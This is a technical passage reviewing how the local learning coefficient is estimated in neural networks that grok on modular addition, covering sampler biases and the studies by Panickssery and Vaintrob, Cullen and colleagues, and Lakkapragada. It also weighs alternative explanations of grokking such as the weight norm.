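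A smaller study, Lakkapragada's *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), found somewhat low estimates. Lakkapragada trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of $r$ neurons, giving $200r$ weights. Inserting any invertible $r \times r$ matrix and its inverse between the two layers doesn't change the function, so $r^2$ directions are free. The exact coefficient is therefore $(200r - r^2)/2$, or $100r - 0.5r^2$. Lakkapragada fitted the curve $87.342r - 0.429r^2$ to the estimates.

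| Hidden neurons ($r$) | Exact coefficient | Fitted estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 831 | 13% |
| 50 | 3,750 | 3,295 | 12% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4,444 | 11% |

If the fit has no constant term, the estimates are about 12% too low throughout. An error this uniform would not change which of two networks has the higher coefficient.

Lakkapragada's other test with a known answer, which fitted polynomials of degree $d$ up to about 1,000 to 500 points, gave a less uniform error. A polynomial is a regular model, so its coefficient should be about $d/2$, but the estimates were lower, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so they can't agree on a whole interval. This contradicts Lakkapragada's suggestion that restricting the inputs to an interval makes the model singular because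 different polynomials could then agree on every input.

Two other explanations seem more likely. The first is that high-degree terms barely affect the loss. When the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, $x^{20}$ never exceeds one millionth, so changing its coefficient by 1 adds less than $10^{-12}$ to the squared error, and no practical chain can distinguish that direction from a flat one. The second is that there are too few data points. With 500 points, at most 500 combinations of the polynomial's coefficients affect the training loss, so even the exact learning coefficient under that loss can't exceed 250, which is half the expected value at degree 1,000.

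### Temperature and sample size

In theory, the choice of $\beta$ should not affect the estimate, because the factor $n\beta$ compensates for the smaller average rise in loss at higher $\beta$. But as the table of settings showed, this fails for directions shallow enough for the pull to dominate. It also fails when the loss has a different shape at different heights. For example, the loss $w^2 + 1{,}000w^4$ behaves like $w^4$ except very close to its minimum, so the estimate moves from about 1/4 towards 1/2 as $n\beta$ increases.

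Urdshals and colleagues report that their estimates depend on $\beta$, and that $1/\log n$ was too small for stable sampling in their language models, so they set $n\beta$ to 30 instead. The resulting estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they list as a problem with current practice. The strong pull toward the trained weights may be part of the cause. With $\gamma = 300$ and $n\beta = 30$, a direction in weight space contributes at least half its true value to the estimate only if the second derivative of the loss along it is 10 or more.

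The value of $n$ is also partly set by convention. For a small language model trained on about 5 billion tokens, Lau and colleagues set $\beta$ to $1/\log 100$, where 100 was the training batch size. In modular addition, $n$ is usually the number of training pairs, so networks trained on 30% and 50% of the table have different values of $n\beta$ even if every other setting is the same.

For these reasons, researchers mostly compare estimates made with identical settings. Urdshals and colleagues keep the settings fixed while they follow one model through training, and hypothesise that any bias then affects all the measurements in the same way. This hypothesis is reasonable if the steepness of the loss stays roughly constant, but training can change the steepness greatly.

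### Networks that are not at a minimum

The estimator assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum. A network in the middle of training usually isn't at one, so the loss still slopes downwards in some direction and the chain slides that way. If the slope is a constant $g$, the pull towards $w^*$ stops the slide at a distance of $n\beta g/\gamma$, and the slope lowers the estimate by $(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$. With $n\beta = 556$ and $\gamma = 1$, a slope of only 0.01 that continues for the 5.6 units of the slide lowers the estimate by 31. A network can therefore look simpler just because it is still learning. Some researchers avoid this by sampling only at right angles to the gradient.

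Even a fully trained network may not be at a minimum of the loss. Many networks are trained with a penalty on large weights, and training converges where the slope of the penalty balances the slope of the loss. Lau and colleagues studied image classifiers trained this way but sampled with the loss alone, so those networks were not at minima of the loss being sampled.

A further difficulty is that cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss in the free-energy formula, can have no minimum at any finite setting of the parameters. Once a network gets every training example right, it can usually lower this loss further by scaling up its outputs.

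### Confident networks can look simpler

The scale of the outputs can also change the estimate. The margin on an example is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. Doubling every score doubles the margin without changing any of the network's answers. With two possible answers, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, so doubling the margin from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from about 0.0067 to 0.000045, a factor of about 150. With 97 possible answers and equal scores for the wrong ones, the same doubling cuts the loss from 0.50 to 0.0043.

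The loss surface becomes flatter at the same time. In the two-answer case, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin also falls by a factor of almost 150. If the network doubles its scores by doubling the weights of its last layer, a change in an earlier weight moves the margin twice as far, which by itself would make the curvature four times larger. Overall, the loss is about 37 times less curved in the earlier weights.

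Suppose changing a parameter by $w$ raises the margin by $w$ on half the examples and lowers it by $w$ on the other half. The loss has a minimum at $w = 0$, and the exact LLC is 1/2 whatever the margin. But with $n\beta = 556$ and $\gamma = 1$, perfect sampling gives an estimate of 0.38 at a margin of 5 and 0.016 at a margin of 10.

This calculation uses an idealised parameter rather than a trained network, but it suggests that a memorising network's estimated LLC could fall during long training because the network becomes more confident, even if it learns no rule. Training with squared-error loss is less likely to keep scaling up the outputs, because overshooting the target raises the loss. With cross-entropy, comparing networks at equal training loss would remove part of the effect.

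### Measuring part of a network or part of the data

A refined LLC restricts the measurement to some of the weights or to some of the data. To refine by weights, researchers freeze every parameter outside a chosen component at its trained value and sample only the parameters inside it. Wang and Murfet use this kind of restriction to measure how much freedom each attention head in a small transformer has. (An attention head is a part of the network that passes information between positions in the text.)

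Refined values for separate components don't add up to the value for the whole network. For the loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$ at the origin, freezing either parameter at zero makes the loss zero for every value of the other. Both refined LLCs are therefore 0, though the full LLC is 1/2. For the loss $(w_1 + w_2)^2$, the refined LLCs are 1/2 each and sum to 1, but the full LLC is 1/2.

Researchers refine the LLC by data by keeping the network as it is and replacing the training loss with the loss on another dataset. Wang and Murfet did this with 15 transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts only properly nested strings, and the other accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When Wang and Murfet added strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, the estimated LLC rose substantially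 in models that had learned the nesting rule and hardly changed in models that had learned the counting rule. A second set of strings, designed to raise the LLC of the counting models, instead lowered it in all the models, with the largest drop in those that had learned nesting.

Wang and Murfet use the samples to predict how the LLC would change if a single example had slightly more weight in the data. They base the prediction on how closely the loss on that example rises and falls with the overall loss across the samples.

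Refining the LLC by data is riskier for a network that has memorised its training data. If the network has stored half the addition table, the loss on the other half probably still slopes steeply. An LLC estimated on those unseen sums could then be negative, and it would give little information about how the network stores the sums it has seen.

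## What values do memorising and generalising networks have on modular addition?

The estimated LLC grows in proportion to the modulus $p$ when a network generalises on modular addition, and roughly in proportion to $p^2$ when it memorises a random table of the same size. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, found both patterns during a two-day hackathon, using networks with at most a few thousand parameters. The counting argument predicts this if a rule needs weights for each number and a lookup table needs weights for each pair of numbers. But the exact formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived for another kind of network seem to give the generalising solution the higher LLC.

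### Addition tables and random tables

The 2023 networks have a single layer and a learned embedding, which gives each number its own vector. Panickssery and Vaintrob trained them on addition modulo various primes up to 53, ran SGLD at the end of training, and averaged the estimates over five runs for each prime. They did this for three architectures, the largest more than three times the size of the smallest. They give the sizes as about 500 to 8,000 neurons, but they probably mean parameters, because a network with even 500 neurons could easily store the largest random table they tried, but theirs had trouble with it.

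The memorising networks are trained on a random commutative operation instead of modular addition. Each pair of numbers gets a random answer, except that $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ get the same one. Apart from this symmetry there is no rule to find, so a network can only fit the answers by memorising them. Here $p$ doesn't need to be prime, so the values used are multiples of 5 up to 40.

For addition, the estimates were close to $8p$. For random tables up to $p = 25$, they were almost exactly $0.8p^2$ plus a constant, where $0.8p^2$ is the number of pairs in a training set of 80% of the table. The table below gives the values of both formulas without the constant.

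| $p$ | Generalising ($8p$) | Memorising ($0.8p^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 200 | 500 |
| 40 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 53 | 424 | 2,247 |

The curves cross at $p = 10$, below which networks that store the table have a lower learning coefficient than networks that compute sums. The counting argument predicts such a crossing, but the study did not test it because the smallest prime it used was 23.

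The figure of $0.8p^2$ counts $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ as separate pairs, which gives 500 at $p = 25$. A network that treats its two inputs alike has less to store. If the training set is a random 80% of the ordered pairs, it contains only about 308 distinct unordered pairs, and counting 80% of the unordered pairs would give 260. Such a network would also get about three quarters of the held-out pairs right, because their mirror images are in the training set. So it is unclear whether the coefficient is one per stored answer or somewhat more, though it grows quadratically with $p$ either way.

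### How much the match with theory supports

The ranges of $p$ in the two series hardly overlap. Panickssery and Vaintrob put most trust in the random tables up to $p = 25$, and the primes begin at 23, so the two series can be compared at only about one point. They also measured random tables up to $p = 40$, where the memorising networks still had clearly higher estimates than generalising networks of the same architecture. But above 25 the estimates no longer followed the quadratic curve well. The number of parameters in these networks grows in proportion to $p$, while the number of pairs grows with $p^2$, so larger tables leave fewer parameters per pair. A learning coefficient cannot exceed half the number of parameters, so one unit per pair requires at least 1,000 parameters at $p = 25$ and 2,560 at $p = 40$. Panickssery and Vaintrob think larger networks would restore the quadratic fit.

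Another problem is that the networks being compared differ in their data as well as their kind of solution, because the memorising networks stored random answers instead of sums. A network that has memorised half an addition table might have a different coefficient from one that has memorised half a random table. The only networks in either study that had memorised sums were those measured partway through training.

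The straight line for addition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of parameters is roughly linear in $p$. An estimator that returned a fixed fraction of the parameter count would therefore produce a straight line too. The random table counts against this explanation, since the same architectures give a curve there.

Panickssery and Vaintrob give $4p$ as the smallest possible effective dimension of a network of this design that adds correctly. They leave the derivation to another post, but a simple count gives the same number. The rotation mechanism places each number on a circle, which takes two coordinates for each of the $p$ inputs and two for each of the $p$ possible answers. The measured slope of the line was about twice this, and they suggest that their networks effectively need at least two copies of the mechanism.

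The true gap between the predicted and estimated values may be a factor of four. The paper defines the learning coefficient as the number $d$ for which the near-optimal volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $d = 2\lambda$, but its estimator returns $\lambda$. If $4p$ is a value of $d$, theory predicts $\lambda = 2p$ for a single copy, and the estimates should be compared with $2p$ unless they had already been doubled.

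Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected to be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and took such a close match as good evidence for singular learning theory. That is hard to accept for the absolute values, because they depend on the sampler's settings. When Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's step size and the strength $\gamma$ of the pull towards the trained weights, the estimate for a single trained network changed by orders of magnitude. Panickssery and Vaintrob themselves say that the match holds for an appropriate choice of settings. The dependence on $p$ is more convincing, because the estimates being compared come from the same procedure.

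### Networks with more circuits

A trained network usually runs several copies of the rotation mechanism in parallel, called circuits. Each has a different frequency, which is how many times the angle goes round the circle as the number runs from 0 to $p$. For $p = 53$ there are 26 possible frequencies. A circuit is easy to spot in the embedding because the $p$ vectors form a near-perfect circle when projected onto the right plane. Panickssery and Vaintrob counted circuits by looking for these circles.

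At $p = 53$, training runs produced networks with four to seven circuits, but the estimated LLCs were all within about 10% of each other. If each circuit added the same amount, a network with seven would have an estimate 75% higher than a network with four.

Their explanation is that the circuits are redundant. Let $w_1$ measure the damage to one circuit and $w_2$ the damage to another. If the network needs both, the loss is something like $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, and $\lambda = 1$. If either is enough, the loss is more like $w_1^2 w_2^2$, which is zero as long as one circuit is intact. The coefficient is then 1/2, the same as for a single circuit. The Hessian can't show this, because all second derivatives of $w_1^2 w_2^2$ vanish at the origin and the effective dimension would be zero.

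They extend this to networks that need any $k$ of their $c$ circuits, and say that the coefficient equals that of $k$ circuits on their own. That's right for $k = 1$ but slightly off for $k = 2$. With three one-parameter circuits of which two must work, their idealised loss is

$$w_1^2w_2^2 + w_1^2w_3^2 + w_2^2w_3^2.$$

This is below $\varepsilon$ roughly when all three parameters are below $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which gives a region of volume $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. The long, thin parts of the region along the axes add a volume of the same order. So $\lambda$ is 3/4, compared with 1 for two circuits. For $k = 2$ and $c$ circuits with $r$ parameters each, $\lambda$ is $rc/(2(c-1))$, which is $0.67r$ for four circuits and $0.58r$ for seven. The coefficient still depends only weakly on the number of circuits, but it now falls slightly as circuits are added.

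Panickssery and Vaintrob expect this finding to hold only for moderate penalties on large weights. With a strong penalty the circuits are small, and they expect the coefficient to be proportional to the number of circuits, presumably because confident answers then require all of them. With a weak penalty they expect the estimate to degenerate. They also note that several circuits together reach a much lower loss than they would if the extra ones were simply backups. The result comes from $p = 53$, and their networks converged less well for $p$ above 50.

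*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a theory in which networks with trainable embeddings need only about $\log p$ features, and reports experiments that agree. If each feature's circuit added a fixed multiple of $p$ to the learning coefficient, the total would grow like $p \log p$ and nearly triple between $p = 23$ and $p = 53$, whereas strict proportionality to $p$ would give a factor of 2.3. The near-linear estimates therefore give some indirect support to the view that the circuits' contributions don't add up, although over so short a range $p \log p$ growth could look much like a straight line with an offset.

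In a later post, *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob describes a network by a spectrum of local learning coefficients instead of a single one. He says his experiments with Panickssery confirm his prediction for modular addition but that, as far as he knows, nobody has measured the spectrum for most of his other examples.

### Formulas for a network that squares

Cullen and colleagues use networks with no embedding. Each of the $K$ hidden neurons has one weight for every possible first number and one for every possible second number. Given $a$ and $b$, the neuron adds the two matching weights and squares the sum, giving $(u_a + t_b)^2$. It passes this to $p$ outputs, one per possible answer. Each neuron therefore has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. The loss is the squared error.

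For the memorising stage, they assume that the incoming weights have hardly moved from their random starting values, so that training only adjusts the outgoing ones. The network is then linear in the weights that change, so the coefficient is half the number of independent combinations of them. Each of the $p$ outputs has its own set of $K$ weights, so

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,\min(l, K),$$

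where $l$ is the number of independent patterns that random neurons can produce across the data. They bound $l$ from below by $2p - 1$, which puts $\lambda$ between $\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$ when $K$ is larger than $2p - 1$ but much smaller than $p^2$.

In the generalising stage, all the weights count towards the learning coefficient. Each neuron has $3p$ weights, but doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so only $3p - 1$ independent directions change the output. If changes to one neuron's weights cannot reproduce the effect of changes to the others, the $K$ neurons have $K(3p-1)$ such directions in total, and $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$.

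One of their main experiments has $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$.

| | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | $\tfrac{1}{2}p(2p-1)$ | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper bound | $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$ | 27,136 |
| Generalising | $\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$ | 80,896 |
| Half the number of parameters | $\tfrac{3}{2}pK$ | 81,408 |

The generalising value is 99% of the maximum for any network of this size.

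For this task we can replace the memorising range with a single number. Three neurons can combine to give $(u_a + t_b)^2 - u_a^2 - t_b^2 = 2u_a t_b$. If $u$ and $t$ each have a single non-zero entry, this is non-zero for only one pair of numbers. Combinations of squares can therefore produce any pattern, so $l$ is the number of pairs in the data. The training sets contain 40% of the table, or about 1,124 pairs. This is more than $K = 1{,}024$, so the smaller of $l$ and $K$ is $K$, and the memorising value is 27,136.

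### Why the order comes out reversed

Cullen and colleagues present the generalising formula as a reference value for a typical solution, but say a trained network may have a lower one. If only $K_{\text{eff}}$ of the neurons are distinct and active, they replace $K$ by $K_{\text{eff}}$. With this replacement, the value is below 27,136 only if the network has at most 343 such neurons out of 1,024, and below the lower bound of 2,782.5 only if it has at most 35. They also say that special algebraic relations between neurons could reduce the value. They don't report how many distinct neurons their trained networks have.

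The memorising formula leaves out the incoming weights. If these can also vary, the coefficient of the same solution can increase, but not by much. The training set has 1,124 pairs with 53 outputs each, or 59,572 output values. At a smooth point of the kind the formulas assume, the coefficient is half the number of independent ways these values can change, so it is at most 29,786.

This ceiling also applies to the generalising solution, and 80,896 is far above it. That value also exceeds the ceiling of about 74,400 for the loss on the whole table, which has $53^3 = 148{,}877$ output values. So the generalising formula can't be right for this task at this width.

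The derivation wrongly assumes that every change to a neuron's quadratic function affects the loss. That would be true if the inputs varied freely, but here each input selects exactly one first number and one second number, so a product of the weights for two different first numbers never appears in any output. The formula also misses a symmetry, because adding a constant to all of a neuron's $u$ weights and subtracting it from all its $t$ weights leaves every sum $u_a + t_b$ unchanged. Each neuron therefore has at most $3p - 2$ directions that affect the loss, and about 380 such neurons are enough to reach the ceiling for the training set.

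These corrections remove the reversal, but they also remove any clear gap between memorising and generalising solutions. A typical memorising solution with all weights free has a learning coefficient between 27,136 and 29,786. A generalising solution has a lower coefficient only if it has special structure; otherwise its coefficient would be at about the same upper limit.

At any exact fit to the training set, the outgoing weights alone contribute $\tfrac{1}{2}p$ to the learning coefficient for each linearly independent pattern among the hidden neurons. If all 1,024 patterns are independent, the coefficient is at least 27,136, however well the network generalises. It can be lower only if the patterns become linearly dependent, so it isn't enough for most neurons to have outgoing weights of zero.

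That seems to happen in practice. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, each neuron in a trained two-layer network follows a cosine wave of a single frequency, and the phases of the waves (their starting points on the circle) are spread out. Suppose that the neurons of a squaring network do the same. A neuron with frequency $k$ and phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ computes

$$\left(A\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p} + \phi\right) + B\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k b}{p} + \psi\right)\right)^2.$$

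Expanding the square gives a constant, a wave in $a$ at twice the frequency, a wave in $b$ at twice the frequency, and a product of two waves. Whatever the phases, these terms are combinations of $1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9$ fixed patterns. Any number of neurons with the same frequency can therefore produce at most nine independent patterns. All frequencies share the constant, so $m$ frequencies give at most $8m + 1$ independent patterns.

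| Hidden patterns | Independent patterns | Contribution of the outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 random neurons | 1,024 | 27,136 |
| Single-frequency neurons, all 26 frequencies | 209 | 5,538.5 |
| Single-frequency neurons, 5 frequencies | 41 | 1,086.5 |

This is an example of the algebraic relations that Cullen and colleagues allow for, and it doesn't require the number of distinct neurons to be small. But it isn't a full calculation of the coefficient, because the incoming weights also contribute. Some of their effects appear only at second order, so the loss rises like a fourth power. Each of these quartic directions can still add up to a quarter to the coefficient, and a network with 162,816 parameters can have many of them. The single-frequency structure makes a lower coefficient possible for the generalising solution but doesn't prove that it has one. Whether it does is closely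 related to the open problem on Levine's list.

### Width

The two studies found different relationships between network size and the estimated learning coefficient. In the 2023 study, larger networks had slightly higher estimates, but the estimates grew more slowly than the number of parameters. In the 2026 study, the estimates for fully trained networks grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width generalised.

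| | Panickssery and Vaintrob | Cullen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | learned embedding, single layer | squaring neurons, no embedding |
| Size | up to about 8,000 parameters | 162,816 parameters at $p = 53$, $K = 1{,}024$ |
| Theory for a generalising network | $4p$, whatever the width | $\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$ |
| Estimates as $p$ grows | linear | linear |
| Estimates as width grows | slower than network size | in proportion to width |

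Cullen and colleagues treat the growth of the estimates with $p$ and $K$ as confirming their generalising formula, but the memorising value $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$ and the parameter count $3pK$ are also proportional to both $p$ and $K$. Telling these apart would require absolute values, which the estimates can't provide. The sampler settings in these experiments correspond to $n\beta = 30$, so an estimate of 27,136 would require the average loss to rise by about 905. A network that always outputs zero has a squared-error loss of only about one half per example. The actual estimates must therefore be far smaller than any of the formulas predict, and Cullen and colleagues accordingly interpret them only up to an unknown scale.

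They also conclude from the growth with width that a wide network is not just a narrow one plus redundant neurons, since the two would then have the same coefficient. But their answer to the ordering problem needs most of the neurons to be redundant, so the two claims are compatible only if the number of distinct neurons grows with width while staying below about a third of the total. The inference is doubtful anyway, because an idle neuron can still raise the coefficient by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}p$ through its outgoing weights, and a wide network has more idle neurons.

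The different loss functions could explain much of the disagreement. Panickssery and Vaintrob appear to have trained with cross-entropy. With that loss, an extra circuit makes the network more confident, but the loss stays low if that circuit is damaged. With squared error, every output has to equal a particular number, so if two circuits each supply half of it, damage to either one raises the loss. The loss functions may also explain why the memorising values are on such different scales. Under squared error, storing one pair means fixing 53 outputs, which can add up to 26.5 to the exact coefficient, while the 2023 estimates come to about one per pair.

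The sampler could also be responsible. Cullen and colleagues used $\gamma = 5$, and at $n\beta = 30$ a direction contributes less than half its true value if the second derivative of the loss along it is below about 0.17. When the second derivative is much smaller than that, the contribution is proportional to it. A wider network has more weights acting on the same outputs, so its second derivatives may have a larger sum, and the estimate would then rise with width even if the exact LLC had already reached its ceiling. Training both kinds of network with both losses, and measuring each at several values of $\gamma$, would help to separate these explanations.

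## Does the coefficient fall when a network goes from memorising to generalising?

In small networks that grok on modular addition, the estimated LLC generally rises while the network memorises and falls around the time it starts to generalise. Because the estimates use only the training data, they might help detect generalisation without a test set. However, simpler measurements, such as the size of the weights, change in much the same way in these networks, and it isn't clear that the LLC falls early enough to predict generalisation.

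### Sampling from a network that is still learning

Researchers follow the LLC through training by saving copies of the network, called checkpoints, and running the sampler from each one. Most checkpoints aren't at a minimum of the loss, which tends to make the estimate too low. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob reduced this problem by computing the gradient at each checkpoint and letting the sampler move only at right angles to it.

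Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is $0.01w_1 + w_2^2$. An unrestricted chain drifts along $w_1$ toward lower loss. The gradient at the checkpoint points along $w_1$, so the restricted chain moves only in $w_2$ and gives the correct estimate of about 1/2.

The restriction only partly solves the problem. The loss can curve downwards at right angles to the gradient, and the gradient changes direction as the chain moves, while the restriction stays the same. Panickssery and Vaintrob call the resulting estimates an ad hoc extension of the LLC, with no exact value to check them against. They consider these estimates much more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates at a minimum, though results looked similar from run to run when the settings were fixed.

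They trained networks on addition modulo 53, took a checkpoint every 60 batches, and found that the estimate correlated closely with the test loss. A commenter on their post was less convinced about the early part of the curve, where the test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then dropped sharply. When it dropped, the estimate only started to rise faster, which the commenter thought the falling training loss could explain.

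It is also doubtful whether these networks had a long memorising stage. Dmitry Vaintrob says in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, his conversation with Kaarel, that in most of the architectures he and Panickssery studied, test performance improved rapidly long before training accuracy passed 50%. He calls any such improvement grokking, whether or not the network has memorised first. In networks like these, the curve would show memorising and generalising happening at the same time, rather than one solution replacing another.

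Stan van Wingerden repeated the measurement on a simple model that groks, and the estimate again followed the test loss closely. He sees this as a good sign for applying singular learning theory to ordinary training, but also lists reasons to find it surprising: gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, more training steps aren't the same as more samples, and test loss isn't quite the error in Watanabe's $\lambda/n$ formula.

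### An average over 100 runs

Cullen and colleagues averaged the LLC curve over 100 random seeds. They trained their squaring networks, with 1,024 hidden neurons, on 40% of the table for $p = 53$, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001. (Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero.) Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, but test accuracy stayed low for a long time. The average LLC rose to a peak and then fell while test accuracy climbed. It kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, until it reached a plateau.

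They report the same pattern for other values of $p$, other widths, and other learning rates and weight decays. To compare learning rates, they define the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run. A network that memorises immediately, gets almost no test sums right for 40% of the run and then gets them all right has a severity of about 0.4. They assign zero severity to runs that end below 95% test accuracy, so a network that never generalises gets the same score as one that generalises with no delay.

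Severity and the peak LLC both fell markedly as the learning rate rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate steers training away from regions with a high LLC, though they stress that this is an interpretation they haven't derived. A simpler explanation for the lower severity is that larger steps get the network through the memorising stage sooner. But that wouldn't lower the measured peak unless the true peak occurred between two checkpoints, so the lower peak is the more informative result. It could mean that these networks start learning the rule before they have finished memorising.

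Vaintrob also found that large learning rates favour generalising solutions in modular addition, up to a point. But *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports the opposite effect in one case. With only 20% of the table for $p = 127$ as training data, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalising solutions and a rate of 0.005 led to a memorising one.

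### The Hessian trace follows almost the same curve

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the loss's second derivatives, so it measures total curvature. Cullen and colleagues estimated it at the same checkpoints by multiplying the Hessian by 100 random vectors, which avoids computing the whole matrix. The trace and the estimated LLC moved closely together until the end of grokking. Both peaked before the network generalised and then fell. Once the accuracies had levelled off, the trace began to rise while the LLC kept falling.

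At the sampler settings in these experiments, we should expect the two to agree much of the time. Each chain ran for 700 steps, of which the first 100 were discarded, with a step size of 0.0001, $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 5$. The table gives such a chain's average contribution from a direction in which the loss is quadratic, calculated from the SGLD update rule.

| Second derivative | Exact contribution | Expected estimate |
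|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

Each shallow direction adds about half its second derivative to the estimated LLC, partly because of the pull towards the trained weights and partly because the chain is too short to spread out. If most of the curvature is in shallow directions, the estimated LLC is roughly half the trace, and the two curves have the same shape. As a direction gets steeper, its contribution to the estimate levels off at 1/2, while its contribution to the trace keeps growing.

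This also suggests how the curves could separate. Suppose a network starts with ten directions of second derivative 1 and ends with one direction of 20 and nine of 0.01. The trace rises from 10 to about 20, while the expected estimate falls from 3.0 to about 0.55. The exact LLC stays at 5, though it would have fallen to 1/2 if the nine directions had become completely flat.

Cullen and colleagues think that weight decay keeps simplifying the network after it has generalised, while making the remaining directions steeper. The example is consistent with the steepening, but these estimates can't show whether the other directions became flat or just shallow. Longer chains and a higher $n\beta$ would help distinguish the two. Either way, the separation happens after generalisation, so it doesn't help explain why the network generalised.

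### The size of the fall and the time to grok

If a network moves from a memorising basin to a generalising one with lower free energy, the size of the drop in free energy might be related to how long the move takes. Lakkapragada tested this on 500 networks of Panickssery and Vaintrob's design, training each on 40% of the table for $p = 53$. Of these, 168 (33.6%) grokked. For those 168, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking, and combined it with the training loss to get the free energy.

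The training set has about 1,124 pairs, and $\log 1{,}124 \approx 7.0$. So a fall of 10 in the estimated LLC lowers the free energy by about 70 nats, and a fall of 0.01 in the training loss lowers it by another 11.

The hypothesis comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to its activation energy. The hypothesis predicts a straight line between the free-energy change and the logarithm of the time to grok. Lakkapragada found a line with a negative slope and a low $R^2$, so the free-energy change accounts for little of the variation in time. Lakkapragada considers this result consistent with the hypothesis.

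The predicted sign of the slope depends on which version of the hypothesis we use. The formula makes the time proportional to $\exp(\beta_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta F)$ with a positive $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, which gives a positive slope. In the verbal explanation, larger drops take longer, which gives a negative slope if we count a drop as a negative change. The analogy with chemical reactions is also flawed, because the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on the difference in free energy between them. Lakkapragada proposes estimating such barriers in future work.

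Lakkapragada plots the changes in the estimated LLC as a histogram, but the text doesn't state the average change or how many networks' estimates fell. The LLCs are also reported only for runs that grokked. To know whether a fall is related to generalising, we'd need to compare these networks with ones that kept memorising for just as long.

Lakkapragada ran the same test on a different task, using Anthropic's toy models of superposition. These are tiny networks whose weights, when plotted, form polygons that gain corners in sudden steps during training. Lakkapragada trained 60 of them and counted a transition wherever the smoothed training loss dropped by at least a tenth of its total fall. The fitted line sloped upwards with this method but downwards with a cruder one, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. These transitions also differ from grokking because they show up in the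 training loss.

### Explanations of grokking that don't use the coefficient

The best-known alternative concerns the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) compares training and test loss at different weight norms. The training loss is typically L-shaped, meaning that it is low at every norm above some value, while the test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its test loss is still high, and it generalises once the norm has fallen far enough.

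Weight decay could bring the norm down. In its simplest form, each training step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. If this shrinkage alone set the delay, doubling either of them would halve the time to grok. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted the time to grok across 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.732 and gives these effects:

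| Change | Time to grok falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Twice the training data | 4.1 |
| Twice the weight decay | 1.6 |
| Twice the learning rate | 1.4 |
| Twice the width | 1.2 |

Kataria found that the norm fell steadily through the transition, as Liu and colleagues would expect. But weight decay and learning rate both have less effect than the simple calculation predicts, and the amount of data matters far more than either.

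In Cullen and colleagues' runs, the learning rate times the weight decay is only one billionth. Over the roughly 900,000 steps of their baseline run, weight decay this weak shrinks the weights by less than 0.1%, which seems too little to cause grokking. But some optimisers amplify weak weight decay by rescaling small gradients.

The weight norm does not always fall either. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) describes a network that grokked on images of handwritten digits while the norm was rising. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* reports grokking under a light penalty on other properties. For example, lightly penalising the number of non-zero weights can produce grokking when a solution with few non-zero weights generalises.

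Another explanation is that generalising circuits are more efficient. Vikrant Varma, one of its proponents, discusses it on the podcast AXRP (2024). As Kaarel and Dmitry put it, a generalising circuit uses the same weights for many examples, so it can give equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm than a collection of memorising circuits. A network trained with weight decay should therefore end up with the generalising circuit. This resembles the counting argument for the LLC, but it sums squared weights instead of counting the parameters that must stay fixed.

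Kaarel objects that this explanation doesn't account for why the network memorises first, and that it may not work without weight decay. Vaintrob replies that storing one example takes effectively one weight, so the network learns to do it quickly. He also reports that his networks often generalised without weight decay. He thinks starting from small weights can have a similar effect to weight decay, because it makes solutions with a small norm easier to reach.

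A further explanation for the delay in generalising is that the hidden layer learns late. At first only the outgoing weights change much, and the network fits the training data using the random features its hidden neurons already compute. Later the hidden neurons learn features that suit the task. Cullen and colleagues build on this account and use the LLC only to rank the two kinds of solution. The explanations are therefore compatible, but then the LLC doesn't explain the delay.

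### A model that groks without a fall

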